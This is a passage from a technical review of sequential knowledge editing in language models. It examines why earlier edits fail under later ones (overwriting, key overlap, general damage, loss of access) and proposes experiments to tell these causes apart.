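When Hu and colleagues removed the facts that caused jumps, the edited layer still drifted steadily from its original weights. Choosing a layer for each edit may reduce this drift by dividing the edits among several matrices. But unlike with ROME, a later edit to layer 3 can then shift the key of an earlier edit to layer 17.

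### Fewer layers, or fewer neurons

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that MEMIT spreads its edits badly across layers. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with MEMIT's target for that layer and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The rise was close to 1 in the last edited layer but below 0.1 in the first. When they instead searched for a separate target at each layer, the rise was close to 1 in every edited layer.

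This comparison is unfair to MEMIT, which gives the first of its five layers only a fifth of the residual and relies on the others for the rest. The direction of the values is more informative, because the further a layer was from the last one, the less its intended value resembled the one found by a separate search. So the change layer 4 should add differs from the one that works after layer 8 in direction as well as size.

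Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the weights and conclude that it grows with the number of sequential edits, because the sum over earlier keys grows. But that sum appears inside an inverse, so its growth should generally shrink the bound. The error could still grow if the residuals do.

A proposed remedy, BLUE, edits only the first and last of the usual layers and searches for a separate target at each. Adding it to MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE improved performance by an average of 35.59 per cent on three models and two datasets when edits were applied in successive batches. BLUE changes both the number of layers and the targets, so the gain could come from either. Later edits to the first layer can still shift keys in the last one.

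Jiang and colleagues' editor, NSE, selects neurons instead of layers. Each coordinate of a key is the activation of one neuron. NSE ranks the neurons by the size of their activation for the new fact, takes the smallest group that accounts for a set share of the total, and changes only the weights attached to those neurons. Within the edited matrix, this change barely affects an earlier edit whose key has little activation in those neurons. The selection offers little protection if both facts rely on the same strong neurons.

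NSE also goes through the layers repeatedly until the hidden state for each new edit is close enough to its target. This corrects errors that build up between layers during the current round, but not the shifts NSE causes for edits from earlier rounds. Jiang and colleagues report that NSE clearly outperformed other editors that change weights. NSE also computes targets on the original model and protects earlier keys, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of selecting neurons.

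### Does spreading edits over layers improve retention?

None of these comparisons directly tests how the choice of layers affects the survival of earlier edits. MEMIT spreads each edit across several layers while ROME changes only one, but their update rules differ too. Results for MEMIT also conflict. On GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that MEMIT lost far fewer earlier edits than ROME, while Hu and colleagues found that MEMIT retained none.

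The interference formula suggests that if five layers each deliver a fifth of the same residual, the total interference with an earlier edit is that residual times the average key overlap across the layers, ignoring shifted keys. An overlap of 0.3 in one layer and 0 in the other four gives an average of 0.06. If the overlap is 0.3 in all five, spreading the edit does not reduce interference. Spreading therefore helps only if keys that are close in one layer are further apart in others, and shifted keys could cancel the benefit.

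Researchers could test this directly by making the same edits in the same order, with the same update rule, once in a single layer and once in five layers. They would check each edit immediately and again after later edits. To tell whether an edit failed because its stored entries were damaged or because its keys shifted, they could save each edit's key at every layer and feed the saved keys back into the model when the edit fails. If the model then gives the right answer, the stored entries still work and shifted keys caused the failure.

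## Edits that can no longer be recalled but leave a trace

When an edit fails only because its keys have shifted, the model no longer gives the edited answer, but its weights still carry a measurable trace of the edit. This is a case of *loss of access*, as distinct from *erasure*, in which the weights are the same as if nobody had made the edit.

ROME's formula can produce either. Suppose two edits use the same key k, and write uᵀ for the row vector in ROME's update, which is scaled so that uᵀk = 1. The first edit adds (v₁ − W₀k)uᵀ to the original matrix W₀. The second adds (v₂ − v₁)uᵀ, so v₁ cancels:

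W₂ = W₀ + (v₂ − W₀k)uᵀ.

The second edit alone would have produced this same matrix if its target v₂ had been the same, in which case no test of the weights could reveal the first edit.

When two edits use different keys, part of the first survives the second. In the earlier two-key example, ROME's second edit changed the weights from (1, 0) to (0.04, −1.28), and the output at k₁ = (1, 0) dropped from 1 to 0.04. This edit changed the weights only along k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). In the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), the matrix still returns 0.8, as it did after the first edit, whereas the unedited matrix returned 0. The first edit has therefore left a trace in the weights, although its own key no longer retrieves it. Working out from the 0.8 that the lost value was 1 would require knowing both keys and the original weights.

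### Evidence that separates the two

When a model gives a wrong answer about an edited fact, the edit may be completely gone or may have left a trace. To look for a trace, researchers can measure something the edit changed, such as the probability of the edited sentence, and compare it with the same measurement for facts the model was never taught.

To show that the trace still holds the edited fact, researchers must get the model to give the answer again without supplying it, for example by using a new prompt or removing part of the later weight changes. Reloading a saved copy of the weights would not count, because the copy contains the fact. The same method should also fail on comparable facts that the model never learned. Otherwise, it may only be helping the model guess.

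Relearning offers more indirect evidence. People relearn a forgotten association faster than they learn a new one, which suggests that part of the old one remained. Psychologists call this effect *savings*.

### Twenty invented facts

To follow edits from creation to loss, O'Neill (*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, 2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, training a separate LoRA adapter on each fact and merging it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts contradict an ordinary expectation; for example, Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions ask for the fact itself, and others require using it, such as how to liquefy a solid sample of Zorvathine. The unedited model answered 1 to 7 per cent of them correctly, depending on the type of question, and 75 to 99 per cent when the fact was in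 its prompt.

O'Neill compared two kinds of training text for the edits. One mostly repeated the same statement of each fact. The other gave varied examples: paraphrases, questions with answers, worked-out implications and contrasts with what would ordinarily be expected. After twenty edits, accuracy on the earlier facts was 1 per cent with repeated statements and 46 per cent with varied examples. The repeated statements had worked at first, with 65 per cent of answers correct before any later edits. On a second set of facts, accuracy was about 3 per cent with repeated statements and 37 per cent with varied examples. When O'Neill extended the varied-example run on that set to a hundred edits, accuracy fell to between 25 and 28 per cent and levelled off there.

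It would be natural to conclude that varied examples store a fact more durably. A crossed experiment with 24 original facts and ten later ones points elsewhere. O'Neill varied the training of the original facts and of the later facts independently, and measured the retention of the original ones, in per cent:

| Training of the original facts | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
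| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Retention of the original facts depended mainly on how the later facts were taught. Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of one repeated sentence raised retention by 37.6 points (95 per cent interval 28.9 to 46.3). Making the same switch for the original facts changed retention by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1), which is indistinguishable from no effect. When the later training was varied, a fact learned from one repeated sentence survived about as well as any other.

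The experiment does not show which property of the later edits matters, because O'Neill did not match the size of the weight changes. Training on repeated statements may change the weights more. It also does more general damage. Over twenty such edits, scores on a set of general tests fell from about 80 per cent to between 3 and 37 per cent. With much shorter training for each fact, the general score was 54 per cent, but retention was still only 6 per cent.

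A penalty on changes to the model's predictions had a larger effect. In a separate run with repeated statements, the strongest penalty raised retention after twenty edits from 1 to 36 per cent and reduced the loss of general ability from 66 points to 5. The model also learned new facts less well, with 49 per cent of answers correct right after training. The training text was as repetitive as before, so repetition alone cannot explain the near-total loss. A cleaner test would make both kinds of later edit the same size and compare retention again.

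### How much of the edit remained

The nineteen earlier facts in three training runs make 57 pairs of a fact and a run. With repeated statements, 54 of these pairs failed every question after the twentieth edit. For each of them, O'Neill calculated how much of the original gain in the statement's log-probability was left:

R = (log p now − log p before the edit) / (log p right after the edit − log p before the edit).

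R is 1 if the statement keeps all the likelihood it gained from the edit and 0 if it is as unlikely as it was before the edit. The median R for the forgotten facts was 0.69, and none came close to 0. Part of this gain is not specific to the facts, because the edits also raised the likelihood of invented statements that the model had never seen. After a correction for this, the median was still 0.57, so by this measure the edits had left a substantial trace.

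The trace looks larger when measured in log-probability than in probability. Suppose a statement of 15 tokens has a log-probability of −40 before its edit and −2 right after. If 69 per cent of the gain remains after later edits, the log-probability is now about −13.8. The probability of a typical token has gone from 7 per cent to 88 per cent and back down to 40 per cent. The statement as a whole is more than 100,000 times less likely than it was right after the edit, and the model would almost never produce it unprompted.

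The gain may also come from the model learning to spell Zorvathine, a name it had never encountered before the edit. Learning the name makes the whole statement more likely, even if the model retains nothing about the metal's melting point. A more informative measure would score only the words that give the property and compare them with a false alternative, such as a different temperature.

### Where the questions led instead

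In the 54 failed pairs, 225 of 327 wrong answers contained material from a later fact, though O'Neill says in the main text that it came from the newest fact. The proposed explanation is that later edits redirect the questions that used to lead to earlier facts, while the earlier facts stay in the weights.

However, a model that answers every question with its latest edit would give the same wrong answers. Something similar happened in another of O'Neill's tests, where the model had received only one edit, with a repeated statement. It answered every question with that statement, even though its prompt contained the facts it needed. Because there was no earlier edit, nothing could have been captured from one. The varied-example runs can't settle which explanation is right, because only three of their pairs failed every question. In those three, about 1 per cent of the wrong answers contained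 a later fact.

So nearly all the evidence for a trace comes from the models with the worst general damage. This matters because losing access to a particular fact should leave other abilities intact. When O'Neill put the forgotten statements back into the prompt, the repeated-statement models answered only 14 per cent of the questions, while the varied-example models answered 77 per cent. The varied-example models could therefore still use a fact when the prompt supplied it, but this isn't recovery, because a model that had never learned the fact could have done the same. The varied-example models also lost general ability, with average benchmark accuracy falling from 81 to 62 per cent over the twenty edits.

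There was no sign that the model relearned forgotten facts faster than it learned new ones. One forgotten fact from the varied-example runs took all the training steps allowed, while a fact that was new to the model took eight. O'Neill suggests that retraining first has to displace the newer material that the model now gives in answer to the questions. The comparison is only anecdotal because it involves one fact of each kind.

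A model can also recall a fact for some questions but not others before any later edit interferes. The model could answer most questions about facts it had learned from varied examples, but when asked simply to state one, it produced the right content 34 per cent of the time. It correctly answered 32 per cent of questions that required two such facts, compared with 91 per cent when both were in the prompt. Recall of these facts depended on the question, as it did for the edits described earlier that worked only in their original wording. A pair that fails every question in a test might therefore still be recalled in response to a question that the test left out.

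### More orthogonal adapters

O'Neill tested whether later edits disturb earlier ones less when their weight changes overlap less, using O-LoRA, a form of LoRA that penalises overlap between a new adapter and the previous ones. The penalty reduced the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 0 means fully orthogonal. Accuracy on earlier facts was almost the same with and without the penalty, at 44.4 and 46.7 per cent, a difference too small to show a clear benefit.

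The overlap between adapters was already tiny, so the penalty had little to remove. This is evidence that overlap was not the main cause of loss in these runs, but it is weak evidence about editors such as ROME and MEMIT, whose keys can overlap much more. A single number for a whole adapter can also miss interference at particular inputs. For example, two adapters may both respond strongly to what questions about invented materials have in common, which would barely affect an average over all their directions.

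The damage was also difficult to predict over a whole sequence of updates. A linear estimate of what one update would do to earlier facts ranked the immediate effects well, with a correlation of 0.80, but over the whole sequence the correlation was −0.26. The effects of successive updates evidently did not add up linearly, so checking each edit only for immediate harm could still allow facts to be lost over a long run.

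### Old facts that return by themselves

Experiments in which forgotten facts came back provide stronger evidence for loss of access. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses *spurious forgetting* to mean drops in performance that come more from a change in how the model approaches a task than from a loss of knowledge.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can fail to recall facts its weights still hold. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, with the answers for each group, such as home towns and employers, drawn from separate lists. They then continued training on new people whose answers all came from B's list. The model soon failed on group A, before it had learned the new facts. As training continued, much of its knowledge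 of A returned, then slowly declined again. The training data no longer contained anything about A, so this knowledge must have been in the weights while the model was failing. When the new answers came from both lists, the model's knowledge of A declined slowly, without the early collapse.

The explanation involves a kind of key overlap that all the facts share. In a simplified memory, Palit and colleagues give fact i the key

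kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction common to every key, eᵢ is a random direction specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on a new fact b moves the hidden state of an old fact a in proportion to the overlap of their keys, which is close to α for every pair. If all the new facts call for a similar change, their effects add up, and every old hidden state moves by nearly the same vector. The old states keep their positions relative to one another, so the information that tells the old facts apart is still there. But the shared shift favours the list that contains the new answers, and the facts about A lose out.

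Normalisation later causes the shift to reverse. It fixes the length of each hidden state, so a large shared component leaves less of that length for the part that identifies an individual fact. This doesn't harm the new facts at first, because the model hasn't yet learned them individually. Once it has, the shared component interferes with them too, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, small overlaps between the fact-specific directions keep moving each old fact separately. These movements have no common direction that training could reverse, and they cause the slow final decline.

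The transformer behaved as this account predicts. For each kind of question about A, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the model's scores for possible answers, then subtracted that average from the scores for every fact. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Changing the learning rate and batch size altered the number of training steps needed to reach the lowest point by up to a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was always about the same.

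They also tested a larger model, OLMo 2 1B, on CounterFact facts it could already recall. Some runs trained it on random details about invented people, and others on the manufacturers of real products. Recall of the old facts dropped in both cases but recovered only in the runs with invented people. A real product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift apparently stayed useful and training never removed it.

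Palit and colleagues then removed the largest singular direction from the total change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both kinds of run, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. One direction per matrix could hardly contain the answers to so many separate facts, so most of the information must have been in the remaining weights. This recovery is much better evidence of lost access than an increase in a sentence's probability.

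These were facts from the model's original training, though, and the new facts were learned together in one long training run. A ROME edit is a single update, with no continued training afterward that could undo a shared shift. Removing the largest direction would also be riskier for edits, because the total weight change from a sequence of edits includes the early edits as well as the late ones, while facts from the original training lie outside the later weight change. A fair test would remove the largest direction only from the changes made after the edit in question. It would also have to look for recovery in models that kept their general ability, and most of O'Neill's failed edits were in models that had lost it.

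### Original facts hidden by an edit

Other experiments recover the answer that a model gave before an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* does this by setting some of the edited weights to zero. It trains one mask, a list of which weights to remove, on many ROME edits at once, and another on a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits. Training rewards masks that make the original answer more probable than the edited one, remove few weights and keep the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model.

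The masks also worked on edits that they had not been trained on. They removed between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited matrix, which made the original answer more probable than the edited one for 68 to 82 per cent of test edits, depending on the model and editor, compared with at most 7 per cent without a mask. On a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 60 to 78 per cent of test edits. Masking raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5 in Llama-3.2 3B after MEMIT edits, but lowered it from 44.5 to 25.7 in GPT-2 XL, repairing part of the damage that ROME had done.

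The researchers explain the result by saying that an edit adds an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, which later attention layers amplify until it overrides the original answer. The masks removed most of that amplification. When the researchers kept a mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so the masked weights matter for making edits as well as keeping them. But a much cruder method, zeroing the 30 per cent of weights that had changed most, also made the original answer the top prediction again in over 90 per cent of cases, so almost any sufficient disruption of the new value may restore the original answer.

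These results concern the recovery of original facts hidden by an edit, not of edits lost to later ones. Each ROME test involved a single edit, and the MEMIT edits were all made at once. Original facts are also easier to recover, because pre-training can store a fact along several routes through the model and ROME changes only one layer, so the other routes remain. An edited fact is stored only in the few matrices the editor changed, and later edits usually change the same ones.

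A model's original answers can sometimes be recovered without changing the edited weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short sequence of input vectors to place before a question. The vectors restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80 per cent of the edited facts that were not used to train them. The technique also improved recall in unedited models, so some of the facts it recovers may have been hard to recall before any edit.

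## What retention curves show about where edits are stored

Palit and colleagues recovered forgotten facts by changing the model's weights, which showed that the facts were still stored there. Most retention studies only count correct answers as edits accumulate, so any conclusion about storage has to come from the shape of the retention curve. That shape is not enough to show that edits share weights and overwrite each other when the curve is steep, or that the model stores them separately when it is flat.

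Inferring where edits are stored from a retention curve assumes that the edits worked initially, that a wrong answer means something changed where the edit was stored, and that only one kind of storage could have produced the curve. The last assumption is the weakest, as two hypothetical memories show.

One memory has 250 separate slots and fills them in rotation, so edit 251 replaces edit 1. Another writes every edit into the same weights. Each new edit moves all the earlier values one small step in the same direction, and a value that has moved 250 steps no longer gives its answer. In both memories, an edit survives 249 later edits and fails at the 250th, so the retention curves are identical at every age and load even though the edits are stored differently.

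Undoing a single edit can distinguish the two memories. Just after edit 251 has made edit 1 fail, undoing edit 251 restores edit 1 in both. Undoing edit 100 instead restores edit 1 only in the second memory, where undoing any one of the edits made after edit 1 is enough.

### What each explanation predicts

A curve that pools all the tests in a growing sequence also mixes the effects of age and load. Comparing early and late edits in one final model holds load constant, so the table gives predictions for that comparison.

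| Explanation | Early edits compared with late ones | Edits most likely to fail | What else a test would find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwriting | Worse | Those whose key a later edit reuses | The later edit's answer in place of the earlier one |
| Key overlap | Usually worse | Those whose keys are close to the keys of later edits | Values that have moved further where keys overlap more |
| General damage | About the same | Any | Failures on unrelated tasks |
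| Loss of access | Worse or about the same | Those whose questions no longer lead to the right key or entry | A trace in the weights, and answers that return with a different prompt or key |
| The edit never worked | About the same or better | Those that are hard to insert | A failure right after the edit |

Comparing early and late edits can't distinguish between overwriting, key overlap and loss of access, because all three can make early edits do worse than late ones. If the two groups do equally badly, the cause could be general damage to the model, loss of access or edits that never worked.

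The predictions also depend on the editor. With ROME, overlap hurts early edits more than late ones, but it would affect both equally under the batch-equivalent rule with fixed keys and targets.

Even general damage can favour late edits. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the new answer is probable in the current model, including any damage it already has. The newest edit can therefore work in a badly damaged model, while an edit made 50 steps earlier was fitted to weights that have since changed. Damage affects early and late edits equally only in special cases, for example if most of it comes from the last update.

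### The first and last quarter of a sequence

Nikandrou and colleagues used five editors to teach Qwen3-VL (4B) to name things it had failed to recognise in pictures, then compared early and late edits in the final model. One editor fine-tuned the connector, which passes image information to the language model. Another fine-tuned the second feed-forward matrix of the last language layer, and a third changed the same matrix with DPO, which trains the model to prefer the correct answer to its own earlier mistake. The other two were versions of WISE, one with a router trained on unrelated text questions and the other with a router trained on unrelated image questions.

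The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the earliest quarter of the edits before the arrow and the last quarter after it.

| Editor | Original question | Paraphrased question | New image of the same thing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 8.8 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 43.2 | 2.7 → 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 19.2 → 54.4 | 16.0 → 39.2 | 10.4 → 35.2 |
| DPO, last layer | 16.8 → 56.8 | 16.8 → 44.0 | 15.3 → 34.7 |
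| WISE, text router | 29.6 → 24.8 | 28.0 → 26.0 | 20.8 → 25.6 |
| WISE, image router | 29.6 → 31.2 | 32.0 → 28.7 | 26.4 → 28.0 |

Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and DPO cause models to forget earlier edits. WISE did about equally badly on earlier and later edits, so they argue that forgetting does not explain its poor scores and that the scores are consistent with interference among the accumulated edits.

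The paper does not give the total number of edits behind these figures. Its longest runs had 250 edits, but by then fine-tuning the last layer had brought average performance close to zero, which doesn't fit the table. Every score on the original questions is a multiple of 0.8 per cent, which is what 125 tests would give. That suggests each score covers 25 edits in each of the five random orders, or a quarter of a 100-edit run.

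The fine-tuning result is solid evidence that early edits did worse. The early edits are unlikely to have failed from the start, because the model had changed very little when they were made, and these three methods succeeded 98.5 to 100 per cent of the time on an unedited model. If some late edits never worked, the model retained a larger share of the working ones than the table shows, so the true gap in retention is wider.

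But we can't infer much from the result about where the edits are. Late edits did far better than early ones on the original questions both in the connector, which comes before the language model, and in the model's last layer, by 45 and 35 points respectively. WISE has a very different pattern, although its side memory is a copy of the same kind and size of matrix that fine-tuning changes in the last layer. Here the pattern seems to depend more on the update method than on the location, but the comparison isn't a clean test because WISE worked at layer 22 of 36 and also had a router.

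### Would edits that never worked look the same?

For WISE, a final score near 30 per cent doesn't show how many edits worked at first, and the early and late edits may have reached it for different reasons. If many of the late edits never worked, the model could have forgotten many of the early ones and still scored about the same on both groups.

There is some evidence that WISE lost early edits, even though the final model shows no advantage for recent ones. On an unedited model, single edits worked 100 per cent of the time with the text router and 84 per cent with the image router. The first edit in a sequence is also made on an unedited model, so it should work just as often. Unless the success rate collapsed within the first few edits, many edits in the earliest quarter must have worked at first and stopped working later.

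Nikandrou and colleagues made the comparison to separate forgetting from a failure to learn the edits. The comparison can separate the two for the fine-tuning methods, where the gap is large and in the expected direction. For WISE, they would also need to test each edit right after making it.

### Side memories with a router

Side memories are useful for checking inferences from retention curves because we know where the edits are stored. However, an edit can still fail while its stored entry is intact if the question is not matched to the right part of the memory.

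WISE routes each question either to the original matrix W or to its edited copy, W′. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, describe a similar router for their own editor, KDE. It measures how differently the two matrices respond to the question's key k:

A = ‖(W′ − W)k‖.

The model uses the copy if A is at or above a threshold, set to the lowest A among all the edited prompts. Otherwise, it uses the original. By default, training pushes A below 5 for unrelated questions and above 20 for edited ones.

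Suppose three edited prompts have A values of 22, 25 and 30, so the threshold is 22. A paraphrase with a value of 18 goes to the original matrix and gets the old answer, although the edit is intact in the copy. A fourth edit with a value of only 12 lowers the threshold to 12. The paraphrase then reaches the copy, but so does an unrelated question with a value of 14. Every later edit also changes W′, which changes A for earlier questions, so the value for an old edit can fall below a threshold recorded earlier.

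How well a router works depends on its training. After a single edit to Qwen3-VL (4B), WISE scored 38 per cent on unrelated image questions with the text router and 73 per cent with the image router. But the image router also made some edits fail from the start.

Xu and colleagues also followed the first 50 edits of a long WISE run on ZsRE. Between 50 and 3,000 edits, success on those 50 fell by an average of 36 per cent, and success on their paraphrases by 33 per cent. The first 50 edits grew older as the total number of edits increased, so the drop could reflect either change. Xu and colleagues attribute it to later edits disturbing earlier ones, which they call *knowledge coupling*.

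The example doesn't support this very well. One edit is meant to make the model answer "Swan River" when asked about the body of water by Smith Mountain Dam, and the next is meant to make it answer "Smith River" to a reworded version of the same question. The model then blends the two into "Smithan River". The second edit should have replaced the first, so the example shows an incomplete replacement rather than the loss of a fact the model should have kept.

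Edits can also be lost because one matrix has to both store answers and control the routing. In a test of KDE, success after 2,000 edits was 70 per cent when training included the router's goal of separating edited from unrelated questions throughout, and 93 per cent without that goal. Success on paraphrases was 63 per cent with the goal and 81 per cent without it. Both versions stored the same number of edits in the same kind of matrix, so much of the loss came from the matrix's double role. Xu and colleagues therefore train KDE for both goals early in the sequence and only for the edits afterwards. WISE may lose edits for a similar reason, but they did not run this test on it.

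### Separate entries and flat curves

GRACE gives each edit its own entry. In Nikandrou and colleagues' experiments with the 4B model, an entry consisted of a key of 9,728 numbers and a value of 2,560 numbers. A new edit doesn't have to change an old entry, so the retention curve should be flat. Xu and colleagues found such a curve on LLaMA-2 7B, where GRACE answered 98 per cent of ZsRE questions correctly after one edit and 97 per cent after 1,000.

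GRACE's recall was also stable in *UniEdit*, but it barely extended beyond the edited prompts. After single edits to LLaMA-3.1 8B, GRACE got 99.9 per cent of the edited prompts right. On related questions, such as paraphrases and questions that combine several facts, it scored 51.9 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for the unedited model. The unedited score is high partly because most of these questions count as correct if the answer is among the model's top five predictions.

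SERAC, which also keeps edits outside the original weights, scored 83.7 per cent on the same related questions. It differs from GRACE in how it matches questions to edits and produces answers. Storing edits separately therefore does not determine how widely a model can use them.

Retention can also decline when edits are stored as separate entries. GRACE's success declined in the sequential runs of Nikandrou and colleagues, most likely because of the lookup. Many of their edits use nearly the same question, such as "What is this instrument called?", so different pictures may produce hidden states close enough to retrieve the wrong entry.

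And a flat curve can occur without separate entries, as in Anand's AlphaEdit runs, where edit success stayed perfect in badly damaged models.

### A memory in which overlap can be counted

In most models, key overlap is a matter of degree. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edited LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model in which researchers can count the edits that share storage. It has a large table of learned vectors for sequences of two to four tokens. At each position in a text, the model looks up the sequences that end there and mixes their vectors into the input of its first layer.

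EngramEdit leaves all the original weights unchanged and stores an additional vector for certain sequences that end at the last token of the subject's name. These sequences often include a word or two before the name, which vary with the phrasing, so the editor first has the model generate four other versions of each prompt and stores vectors for their sequences too. Two edits share storage only if they use the same sequence. Because the lookup depends only on the text, later edits can't change where a sequence's vector is stored, whereas they can shift the keys in a stack of edited layers.

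Cai and colleagues made 5,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, then tested them all and found 49 failures. Of the 5,000 facts, 433 shared a sequence with at least one other edit, and these accounted for 48 of the failures. Their failure rate was 11 per cent, compared with about 0.02 per cent for the rest. The key-overlap explanation predicts this concentration of losses among overlapping edits. A retention curve would not have revealed it, because the curve would have shown only the overall success rate of 99 per cent.

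The result does not show how the 48 edits failed, because Cai and colleagues did not break down the results by the age of the edit or report testing each edit right after it was made. If two edits that shared a sequence were in the same batch, the update had to be a compromise between them, and one may never have worked. If they were in different batches, the later edit may have overwritten the earlier one. The researchers also observed which facts shared sequences instead of varying this, so those facts may differ from the others in other ways.

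After a run of 2,000 edits, Cai and colleagues switched off some of the stored vectors to test whether they were responsible for the new answers. Before this, the model preferred the new answer for 5,850 of 6,000 prompts, a third of which were original and the rest paraphrased. Switching off a fact's own vectors, between four and five on average, made 5,228 of those prompts fail. Switching off the same number of other vectors for sequences of the same lengths made none fail.

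The remaining 622 prompts are about 11 per cent of the successes. The unedited model had already preferred the new answer for 9.5 per cent of the original prompts and 11.2 per cent of the paraphrases, so most of the 622 may never have needed the edit. The randomly chosen vectors are an imperfect control because they could have been smaller or belonged to rarer sequences. Still, a difference of 5,228 to none is strong evidence that each edit depends on its own few vectors.

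In the same run, about 2 per cent of the paraphrases contained none of the sequences stored for their fact, and they accounted for half of all failures on paraphrases. The edits for those facts could still have been intact, but the wording of the questions did not lead to them.

### Edits that work away from the original fact

Researchers have used the success of edits, as well as retention curves, as evidence of where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues' restoration experiments pointed to middle layers, and ROME worked well there, which could suggest that the edits worked because those layers stored the facts.

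Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* The layers where such restoration experiments located a fact barely indicated which feed-forward layer was best to edit, and an edit could work well in a layer where the experiments had not located the fact. In one variant of the editing task, the location they found was related to the edit's success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

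More recent results also show edits working in very different places. In Qwen3-VL (4B), single edits succeeded at least 98.5 per cent of the time whether they were made in the connector, in a side memory at layer 22 or 28, or in the last layer. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, EngramEdit changes what enters the first layer, and 99.5 per cent of its edits worked after 2,000 CounterFact edits. MoEEdit changes feed-forward matrices in layer 7 of the same model and reached 99.1 per cent. These places can't all be where the model originally stored the facts, so an edit only has to act strongly enough somewhere in the computation between the question and the answer.

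Repeating the new answer may be too easy a test of where an edit is stored, because an edit in the right place should also be available for reasoning. The place or method of an edit does seem to affect reasoning. On questions that required combining two facts, EngramEdit answered 36.9 per cent correctly and MoEEdit 0.6 per cent when step-by-step reasoning was allowed, compared with 9.5 and 3.0 per cent when it was not. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps puts the relevant names into the text, which triggers the stored vectors. That explains how EngramEdit's edits become accessible, but it does not mean that they are stored where the original facts were.

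Nikandrou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a smaller effect. They asked edited models questions that required recognising something in a picture and then recalling a fact about it. Fine-tuning the connector gave scores 2 to 5 points higher than fine-tuning the last layer. An edit late in the network may make recognition possible only after the layers that recall such facts have already run. If so, an edit works better when it comes early enough for later layers to use it.

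If edits survive longest in a certain layer, the model does not necessarily store its facts there. The edits may last longer because keys are further apart in that layer or because the updates are smaller.

### Experiments that would say more

The removal test on EngramEdit could also explain why an edit has stopped working. Researchers could remove the update of one later edit and see whether the earlier edit's answer returns. For ROME, the interference formula predicts that removing edit j will change the value at the earlier key kᵢ by −p(j,i)rⱼ. Researchers could remove the later edit with the largest predicted effect and compare the result with removing another update of the same size.

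If removing one edit restores the answer, that edit was probably decisive. If many removals each move the value part of the way back, the loss built up gradually. Researchers should measure the value as well as the answer, because a partial recovery may not change the answer. Edits made after the removed one complicate the test because they include corrections for it.

Changing the order of two edits that share a key or a sequence would help explain why one fails. Suppose one of the 48 failed edits shares a sequence with an edit from another batch. If swapping them makes the other edit fail instead, the later edit overwrites the earlier one. If the same edit fails in both orders, it is probably harder to insert or less able to withstand a compromise. To tell these cases apart, both edits must be tested immediately after insertion in each order.

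Researchers could separate the effect of key overlap from that of general damage by varying the overlap while keeping the number of edits fixed. They would make one edit followed by 500 others, in separate runs where 0, 50 or 250 of the later edits have keys close to the first edit's key. If overlap is the cause, the first edit should survive less often as that number rises. If general damage is the cause, survival should fall by about the same amount in every run. The later updates need to be similar in size across runs, because larger updates can do more damage whatever their keys. Duan and colleagues ran a small version of this test, in which they varied only whether the last edit was about the same subject as the first.

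Side memories allow an even simpler test. When WISE answers an edited question wrongly, researchers could send the question through the edited copy regardless of the threshold. With GRACE, they could supply the entry stored for that edit. If the model then answers correctly, the edit has survived and the routing failed. If the answer is still wrong, the stored edit has changed or never worked, and a test run right after the edit would show which.
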